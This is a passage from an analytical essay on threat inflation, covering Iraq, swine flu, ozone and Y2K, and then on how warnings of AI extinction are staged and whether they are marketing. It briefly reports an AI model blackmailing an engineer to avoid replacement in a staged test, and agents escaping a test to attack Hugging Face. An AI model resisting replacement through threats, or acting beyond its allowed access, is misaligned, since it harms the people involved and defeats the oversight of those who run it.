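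The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. An American-led survey team spent over a year looking for the weapons and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. No Iraqi nerve gas ever reached al-Qaeda, but defenders of the war cannot easily credit the invasion for that, because Iraq had no stockpile to hand over. The survey's findings cannot show what Cheney or the British prime minister, Tony Blair, privately believed.

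People can recognize threat inflation without knowing what officials were thinking. In 2016 a British inquiry led by John Chilcot found that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". This would have been true even if soldiers had later found a stockpile of chemical weapons. Cheney would then have been right about the weapons, but the evidence of August 2002 still would not have justified his saying "no doubt".

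### Swine flu and the accusation of profit

An alarm is false if the harm it warned of was not coming. Calling an alarm false is a judgment about the outcome, and it does not mean that somebody was wrong to raise it. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast has given a false alarm, but its owner still has good reason to keep it.

In April 2009 doctors in Mexico and the United States identified a new influenza virus, H1N1, which the press called swine flu. It spread easily between people and had killed some healthy young adults. Nobody knew how many people had had mild cases, so early estimates of its death rate were very uncertain. On 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Its alert phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how severe the illness was, and WHO officials described the severity as moderate at the time. But the word "pandemic" reminded many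 people of the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions.

Governments ordered enormous quantities of vaccine, but the disease turned out to be mild for most people who caught it. By the following spring, rich countries were getting rid of their surplus while poorer ones still did not have enough, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010).

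Vaccine makers earned billions of dollars from these orders, and some governments had signed advance contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic. In January 2010 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of pushing the WHO into declaring a "false pandemic". That June the *British Medical Journal* reported that several scientists who had advised the WHO on pandemic influenza had also taken fees from companies that stood to gain, and that the WHO had not made this public.

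The WHO asked a committee of 29 outside experts to review its handling of the outbreak. They began in April 2010, and officials who had run the response firmly denied that anybody had unduly influenced them. In their draft report of March 2011, the experts wrote that they had "found no evidence of malfeasance", according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*. But they also called the WHO's definition of a pandemic "needlessly complex" and criticized the organization for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, Cheng (2011) reported in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*. The WHO's member states received the final report in May at the World Health Assembly and urged one another to support its 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

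"No evidence of malfeasance" is weaker than proof of innocence, and the finding came from a committee that the WHO itself had set up. It is more credible because the committee was willing to criticize the WHO, and because no later document has shown that a company bought the declaration. But the WHO had made the accusation easy to believe, because outsiders could not check whom else its advisers worked for while it kept their names secret.

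It is also not quite clear that the alarm was false. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most victims of influenza are never tested, and an international team later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That is far fewer deaths than in 1918 but still a great many, and a large share were among people under 65. The virus spread as predicted, but those who expected a repeat of 1918 were wrong about its severity.

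Even this does not settle whether governments should have bought the vaccine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stock of vaccine costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of harm in a severe pandemic. Buying it makes sense if the chance of a severe pandemic is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, the government will throw the vaccine away nine times out of ten and will still have been right to order it. To show that the 2009 orders were a blunder, a critic would have to do more than point to unused doses. They would have to argue that a severe pandemic was very unlikely on what people knew that summer, or that the vaccine cost too much for the protection it gave. However, people can use the same calculation to excuse almost anything, because a large enough loss makes even a tiny probability seem worth acting on, so anyone who uses it has to defend the probability they choose.

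The committee's third draft conclusion, as reported in Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*, was that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe influenza pandemic or any comparable emergency. This attracted less attention than the argument about drug companies. Of 128 countries that answered a survey, only 58% had plans for building the public health capacities that international rules required, and only 10% had fully built them. Less than nine years later, Covid-19 began to spread, and it killed many millions of people. It was a mistake to conclude from swine flu that pandemic warnings were a sales technique.

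### The ozone layer and the year 2000

A disaster is averted when it would have happened if people had not acted. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the claim that a disaster was averted always needs an argument, and that argument is unusually good for the ozone layer.

In 1974, Rowland and Molina hypothesized that CFCs destroy ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. A further reaction then frees the chlorine, which can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Other scientists could test each step in a laboratory or with instruments carried by balloons. Beck presented this history as part of the debate about global warming. CFCs do trap heat, but Rowland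 and Molina had warned about ozone loss, which is a separate harm.

CFC manufacturers had a great deal to lose, and they questioned the theory and resisted controls, although the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. By 1984 American scientific advisers had cut their estimate of the eventual ozone loss to a few per cent, and someone judging the threat that year might reasonably have called it overblown. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third. No one had predicted a hole over Antarctica, which formed because chlorine behaves differently on the surface of ice clouds. The original theory was right about the chemical but underestimated the damage it could do, because it left out this effect.

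In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed about two weeks before researchers announced aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. They later tightened the treaty into a near-total ban. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had come to support international limits by 1987. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and historians still argue about how much this influenced its change of position.

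Most of the feared increase in skin cancer never came. In this case, the evidence that the ban on CFCs prevented it goes well beyond the fact that it didn't happen. Scientists measured chlorine in the atmosphere rising before the ban and falling after it, and the ozone hole has slowly begun to heal. When a team led by NASA scientists simulated the atmosphere without limits on CFCs, about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The exact figure depends on the model, but hardly any atmospheric scientist doubts that the treaty prevented serious harm.

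People still disagree about the year-2000 computer bug. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Engineers could confirm the fault by setting a machine's clock forward and seeing what broke, and in the late 1990s some shop tills were already refusing credit cards that expired in 2000. But nobody knew how many faults there were in power stations, banks and hospitals, or whether one failure would set off others. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and consultants and software suppliers profited greatly from the work.

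Then very little happened. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and came through almost as smoothly. This comparison is better evidence than the quiet night alone, but it is not decisive. Some of those countries relied less on computers, and they benefited from corrected software that suppliers had produced for customers elsewhere. There were also real failures. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received the wrong assessment of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is reasonable to think that the repairs prevented a good deal of trouble and that some of the money was wasted, but nobody has established how much of each.

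### Gains and non-events

Somebody gained from each of these alarms, including the one about ozone, which was entirely justified. If well-founded and unfounded alarms both attract people who benefit from them, then finding such a person is weak evidence against the alarm. People also benefit from denying a danger. CFC makers had a market to protect, and Beck described ministers who get their children to eat hamburgers to prove that everything is safe. Somebody's gain is a good reason to examine their claim more closely, but the claim still has to be judged on its merits. In 2002, journalists should have examined the defectors' stories much more closely.

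The absence of a catastrophe is not much more help in judging a warning. Terrorists did not acquire Iraqi weapons, swine flu did not repeat 1918, the ozone layer did not collapse and aircraft did not fall from the sky at midnight on 1 January 2000. Only the ozone layer's survival owed a great deal to precautions, as people learned by studying the chemistry. That makes it the clearest case here of Beck's self-refuting prophecy.

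Whether an alarm was justified at the time depends on what the people raising it knew and how far their claims went beyond that. This is easier to judge when they let others see their reasons. Rowland and Molina published their chemistry, and manufacturers who disliked the conclusion paid for research that might have overturned it. Cheney's audience in August 2002 could not check his evidence in this way.

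## How AI extinction has been staged, and by whom

Since 2023, warnings about AI have come mainly as one-sentence statements, open letters, personal probability estimates, laboratory demonstrations, resignations and essays by chief executives. People can check some of these much more easily than others. Several show an audience that somebody believes in the danger without showing the danger itself.

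### Statements and open letters

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The organizers wanted it to become common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously, and a one-sentence statement was enough for that. It contained no mechanism, date or probability, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. Readers learned who was worried but almost nothing about why. The mention of nuclear war also gave them a familiar image, the mushroom cloud, to attach to a danger nobody had seen. Afterwards it was hard to maintain that only cranks believed in the danger.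 But many of the signatories had learned the argument from one another, so the hundreds of signatures were not all independent evidence for it.

Campaigners have also used open letters to demand limits on AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from new technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, contained rhetorical questions about propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July. In October 2025 the signatories of another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

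"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies released on 28 July 2026, asked for much less. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, so that it could be slowed later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

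This letter showed the public how common the worry was inside the industry. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), everyone on the list, including Amodei, worked for a company that was building frontier models. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Readers cannot check the anonymous ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how many colleagues declined to sign.

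The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Probabilities and laboratory demonstrations

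A researcher who announces her "p(doom)", or personal probability of doom, expresses her own worry as a number. Axios invited readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Airliners have fatal accidents on fewer than one flight in a million, which analysts know from counting flights and crashes. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a judgement, because he had nothing to count, and another expert who had read the same research might have said 1% or 50%.

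People outside the laboratories hear such a number as a safety alarm, and they have a point. Few people would board an aircraft whose designer was very unsure that it was safe. Likewise, if an expert sincerely thinks the chance is one in ten, his being very unsure of that estimate is no comfort.

A single number also leaves out how much the risk depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei criticized those who picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Beck would have agreed, since he thought that every risk presupposes a decision. Amodei's argument is harder to reconcile with his own earlier estimate of 25%, unless he meant that figure as a forecast of how well people would choose. In January 2026,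 he had told readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

A laboratory demonstration shows the public how a real system behaves, which a signed statement or a probability estimate cannot do. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test on its model Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at an invented company and received emails implying that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of the runs.

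The testers had arranged the scenario so that the model had few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Staging the test does not make its result fake, just as crashing a car into a barrier on purpose does not make the damage fake. But drivers do hit walls, while it is debatable how closely the invented company resembled any situation in which people would use the model. The headline of *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) continues that people also deserve "to understand what it means", which is harder than finding out that it happened.

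Governments are part of the audience too. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic cited its own research as significant evidence that models can deceive their users unless developers train them very carefully. Officials who wanted to weigh that claim had to start from experiments the company had designed, run and written up.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hubinger, who still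 worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*.

A resignation shows the public an individual who has given something up. Coxon left Anthropic after four months with none of his shares, because employees must stay for six months before they own any, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

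His posts drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier departures. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million. Hinton, who was far more eminent than any of them, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, but his warning did not have this effect either.

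Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed much more than the argument. Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Pollsters dated the turn to February and March 2026, and in a later survey 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the Hugging Face break-in had also given people a tangible example of AI going wrong. Axios put more weight on the reply from Hubinger, a senior colleague who confirmed Coxon's accusation. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed Coxon's account.

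Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and more people hear it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, and Lichtenberg rightly concludes that Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Hinton. But he then writes as if more than 100 million accounts on X had stated a position. X counts a view when it shows someone a post, and many of those who saw this one may have thought it was nonsense.

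Nobody can separate these causes with much confidence, because they all came together in a single week. People were already turning against data centres when Sharma resigned, so hostility to them probably wasn't enough on its own. Wording may have mattered more than Lichtenberg allows. He calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", whereas Coxon told readers that they might die.

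The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Forlini objected that he had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of a manager ignoring a danger. Coxon told reporters that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He was reporting what his colleagues believed and predicting how competition would affect them. Three of those colleagues backed him up, which is good evidence of opinion at Anthropic but weak evidence that the opinion is right. Coxon also overstated how widely the fear was shared. He attributed it to "the people building AI", but in the same thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake.

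Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### A chief executive's essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, so progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

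Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of ongoing access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense, when studying models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

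Readers could dispute all this, as they could not dispute a signature. Amodei's botnet forecast even has a date, although the words "could be capable" make it harder to prove wrong. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in his January essay he had complained that earlier prophets of doom talked in terms "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". But he also used imagery freely there, writing of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, by Quartz's count.

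The essay spread widely because of who wrote it. Altman and Musk endorsed its call within a day or so. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale to a plan that was nowhere near strict enough. Most people learned about the essay second-hand, and some details were distorted in the retelling. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the break-in at Hugging Face as a mishap in a joint project between Hugging Face and OpenAI, when Hugging Face had been the victim.

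### Who gets to define the danger

Campaigners, scientists, reporters, employees and executives have all helped stage AI extinction, but they have very unequal power to settle what the danger is. Beck called this power the relations of definition. He modelled the phrase on Marx's relations of production, through which the owners of factories dominated everyone else. He thought that in a risk society, people also dominate others through the rules for identifying and proving a risk. In Seoul, Beck divided the relations of definition into four groups of questions.

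Beck asked who determines how hazardous a product is, and whether responsibility lies with those who produce the risk, those who benefit from it or those it may hurt. With AI, it is mostly the developers who determine the hazard. The leading companies write their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, test their own models against them and decide what to publish. They can also rewrite the thresholds, as Anthropic did in its risk report of August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objected that the new wording on biological weapons covered only one route to them, in which a model replaces scarce human experts.

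The US government has taken on a small share of this work. An executive order of June 2026 gives officials 30 days to review the most powerful models before release, down from 90 in a draft, after the industry pushed back, PPC Land reported. That month Amodei asked for something stronger, an agency that could block a dangerous model much as aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft, according to The Decoder.

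Beck also asked what kind of knowledge people have about a danger and who may demand information from whom. AI companies hold the most useful facts about their systems, such as how engineers trained them and what they saw during testing. Outsiders can study what a company chooses to release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), for example, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included in three reports on chemical and biological risks. But an outsider who finds a gap usually cannot fill it. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic controls the contents of its own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

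External auditors see more, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. The WHO invited suspicion in 2009 by keeping similar information secret. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). By November Anthropic had begun working with some, but it did so voluntarily and could stop.

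The fiercest disagreement is over proof. Coxon's critics wanted him to show that a company had done something wrong. The signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted developers to convince most scientists that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it. Neither side can get quite what it asks for, because neither a document nor a test of today's models can prove whether a machine that does not exist would kill people. Since the companies keep building in the meantime, the burden of proof falls in practice on those who want them to stop.

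Beck's remaining questions were who decides on compensation, how precaution works in practice and how far the people most at risk help to write the rules. Victims of a hacked server can go to court, but the only protection against extinction is precaution, and most of that is in the companies' hands. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the developers, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They called the recent incidents a "warning shot" and asked the companies to slow down together, arguing that voluntary coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. It is odd for legislators to petition the firms they regulate, but no single state can set the pace of an international industry. Coxon thought the public had even less say. He called the race a gamble that people should not launch "from a private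 company's Slack", meaning its internal chat.

### The staging of safety

The sociologist Raymond Murphy objected that Beck concentrated on how people make a danger visible. Murphy argued that in the climate dispute, staging safety and discounting the danger are more significant. People do this by promising that markets will produce a miraculous remedy, warning that cutting emissions will destroy jobs, presenting fossil fuels as a cure for poverty, casting the industry as blameless, and calling its critics hypocrites.

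Beck's example of the ministers with their hamburgers shows that he had partly noticed the staging of safety, but he treated it as what officials do when an alarm has caught them out. Murphy described it as constant, and he seems right that it deserves as much attention as the staging of danger. Someone who notices only staged danger will tend to mistake reassurance for fact. Safety is also easier to stage, because any uneventful day can serve as a picture of it.

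President Donald Trump provided a pure example in September 2026. Axios reported that, as calls for rules on AI grew, he responded that the only guardrail the technology needed was a strong and smart president. He gave the public no information about any AI system or safeguard. He offered himself in place of a procedure, which is a poor substitute even for people who admire him, because presidents leave office and cannot personally inspect software.

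On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee this work. But the accord creates no new legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories did not name a common auditor or choose a single method of testing.

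The ceremony gave the public promises it can follow up, and being a ceremony does not in itself make it a fraud. Reporters can ask whether Meta has appointed an auditor, though they may not learn what the auditor found. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as writing the day after the ceremony that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, though the only new evidence at that point was a page of signatures.

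On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". People who fear extinction from AI had used the term for a machine that might kill everyone, but it now became the official name for a field that includes chatbots and spam filters.

### Producers who warn

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2023 that the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and the campaign group PauseAI later printed the remark on a flyer. Beck's theory gave no reason to expect this. In his examples the people who produced a danger mostly played it down, and he expected scientists, journalists and once-marginal campaigners to bring it to public attention. Ungar also expected the alarm to come from below.

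Beck also said in Seoul that climate risks strengthen states and civic movements and weaken global capital, because investors' decisions cause the danger and consumers can punish them for it. With AI, capital has not obviously suffered, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive warned of catastrophe. The American president rejected the slowdown that several company heads wanted and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto described the result as a fearful industry facing fearless governments, which is almost the reverse of what Beck predicted.

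Scientists had warned about their own work before. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments on recombinant DNA, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. But the biologists had no product on the market, whereas frontier AI developers sell the technology they warn about. The developers also differ from the green companies Beck noticed, which profited from a warning by selling the remedy.

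The developers' own explanation is competition. "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A firm that wanted to slow down would therefore need a rule that also bound its rivals, and it could hardly campaign for one without describing the danger in public. Coxon's account of Anthropic was similar but less kind. He wrote that his colleagues understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. That belief would explain why people who give sincere warnings carry on building, though it would also be convenient for them.

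The same company can stage danger and safety at once. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that AI needed speed limits, but also said of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify racing towards superintelligence, and that he asserts it more than he argues for it. The two claims are consistent, since the size of the danger can depend on how careful developers are. But anyone who accepts both has a reason to let Anthropic carry on, and much of the evidence that Anthropic is careful comes from the company itself.

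## The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn of extinction to sell AI. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic does not need a new marketing department because "existential risk" already serves as its marketing.

The charge contains three claims that people often treat as one: that a company benefits from its warnings, that it warns because it benefits, and that the warnings are false. Sales figures and share prices can help show that a company benefits. To show why it warns, critics need evidence of its executives' reasons, such as what they said before they had anything to sell and what they have given up since. A company's accounts can't show whether advanced AI could kill everyone, because that depends on how the systems work.

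Critics also disagree about how the warnings make money for AI companies. Some think the warnings impress customers, some think they impress investors, and others think they lead lawmakers to pass rules that suit the largest companies.

### Impressing customers

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, dismissed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" on the day it was published. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!", like a man who wants bystanders to believe he would win a fight. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, later made a similar complaint to the BBC. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,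 Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

On this account, customers who hear that AI could kill everyone conclude that AI is extremely capable, assume the same of the products on sale today, and become more eager to buy them. Each of these steps can fail. Extinction warnings are mostly about systems that nobody has built, and even Coxon did not think current models could cause extinction. A manager would be mistaken to judge a chatbot that handles invoices by what a future superintelligence might do, but advertisers have often relied on such mistakes.

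Whether a warning attracts customers also depends on its content. If a company says that criminals could use its model to break into banks, customers learn that the model is good at following instructions, including harmful ones. If the company says that engineers might lose control of the model, customers learn that it might ignore instructions, and few of them want that in software with access to their accounts. The marketing theory therefore fits warnings about misuse much better than warnings about loss of control.

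Warnings can also advertise a company's character. In June 2026 many headlines said that Anthropic wanted a pause in AI development. The technology journalist Karl Bode called this "a lot of free marketing" for a company that wants people to think its software is very capable and ethically developed. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode found no serious call for a pause in Anthropic's post, only a remark that slowing down would probably be good if everyone could do it.

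Amodei has more or less confirmed that this sort of reputation is valuable. He wrote in November that many recruits joined Anthropic because they knew it for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. Skilled researchers are scarce, so attracting them is a real commercial benefit. The reputation would be just as valuable if the danger were imaginary or if Amodei had never thought about the money.

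### Impressing investors

Bode expected talk of doom to increase as OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company prepared to sell shares, because they had to justify "insane valuations". The reasoning is that investors pay for future profits, so a company that may soon build a machine able to do almost any job could be worth far more than its present earnings suggest. An executive who says his product frightens him may do more to convince investors of its potential than one who boasts about it.

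An extinction warning may lead investors to imagine larger profits, but it also gives them reasons to doubt that the company will keep control of its AI, or collect those profits before a disaster or a government stops it. The net effect on the share price could therefore go either way. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less.

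Executives can also promise that AI will be enormously powerful without saying it could kill people. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg had earlier called such fears "more hysterical" than valid. All three ran companies that went on to earn or invest vast sums in AI. If extinction warnings were an obviously good way to attract capital, more of the people seeking capital for AI would presumably have issued them. A critic could reply that warnings help Anthropic stand out because Nvidia and Amazon don't issue them. That is a reasonable point about Anthropic, but it is weaker as an explanation of the whole industry.

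### Frightening lawmakers

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes the rules, or influences the people who enforce them, to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In this account, frightened lawmakers pass strict rules that large companies help write, and the cost of complying drives out smaller rivals. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $60 billion could easily pay, but one with revenue of $20 million would go bankrupt.

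Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks's campaign, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about". He complained that companies had hyped these dangers to a level for which there was no evidence. By August 2026 he was attacking proposals for a federal body to test models before release, which he called a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Sacks had a financial interest in the matter, since venture capitalists generally make more money when governments leave young technology companies alone.

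Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, thinks the companies wanted weak rules. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to keep asking for more research, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives deal with the threat of regulation by stressing dangers that have not arrived, which makes present problems look small and suggests that only the people who built the machines can control them. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed.

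Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. That is more plausible than a plot, and they could still believe every word. But he also points out that nuclear companies, which really could cause a catastrophe, always played the danger down. This is a difficulty for the charge, because if frightening people were a good way to avoid regulation, it is strange that no earlier industry discovered it.

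Sacks thinks fear leads to heavy rules that protect large companies, while Kayser-Bril thinks it leads to light rules that spare them, so they cannot both be describing the same strategy. Each might be right about a different country, but if any law would confirm that the companies got what they wanted, the theory explains nothing. It is more useful to ask who would bear the burden of a particular proposal.

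In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and to accept government testing and embedded evaluators. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford these requirements more easily than a laboratory trying to reach the frontier. This is true of the testing, but the waiting period would set the leader back most, because companies behind it could use the time to catch up. A start-up far from the frontier would be exempt from all the requirements.

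The other proposal was a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff, which leaked in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, including, according to critics, parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Anthropic then said it would change the language on state rules. The draft looks like the single, lenient national law that most large companies want from Congress, so it supports Kayser-Bril's suspicion much better than Sacks's.

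### Criticism that spreads hype

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel complained that many critics of technology depend on the hype they claim to oppose, and he called the result "criti-hype". The critic accepts without checking a company's claim that its product will transform the world, and adds only that the transformation will be terrible. One of his examples was writing about social media. Some writers had believed what advertising companies said about their power to steer people's behaviour and then warned the public about mind control, which gave the companies good publicity.

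Reporters do this when they pass on a chief executive's frightening forecast without asking how he arrived at it. Sacks has done it too. According to Freedom Bunker, he has said his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species. That assumes the company can build a superintelligence, which is a very impressive claim to make on its behalf.

Vinsel objects to repeating claims that nobody has verified. That objection does not justify assuming the claims are false, since critics who assume this have not checked them either. Outsiders have been able to check what AI companies said about some of the models they held back.

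### Two models that companies held back

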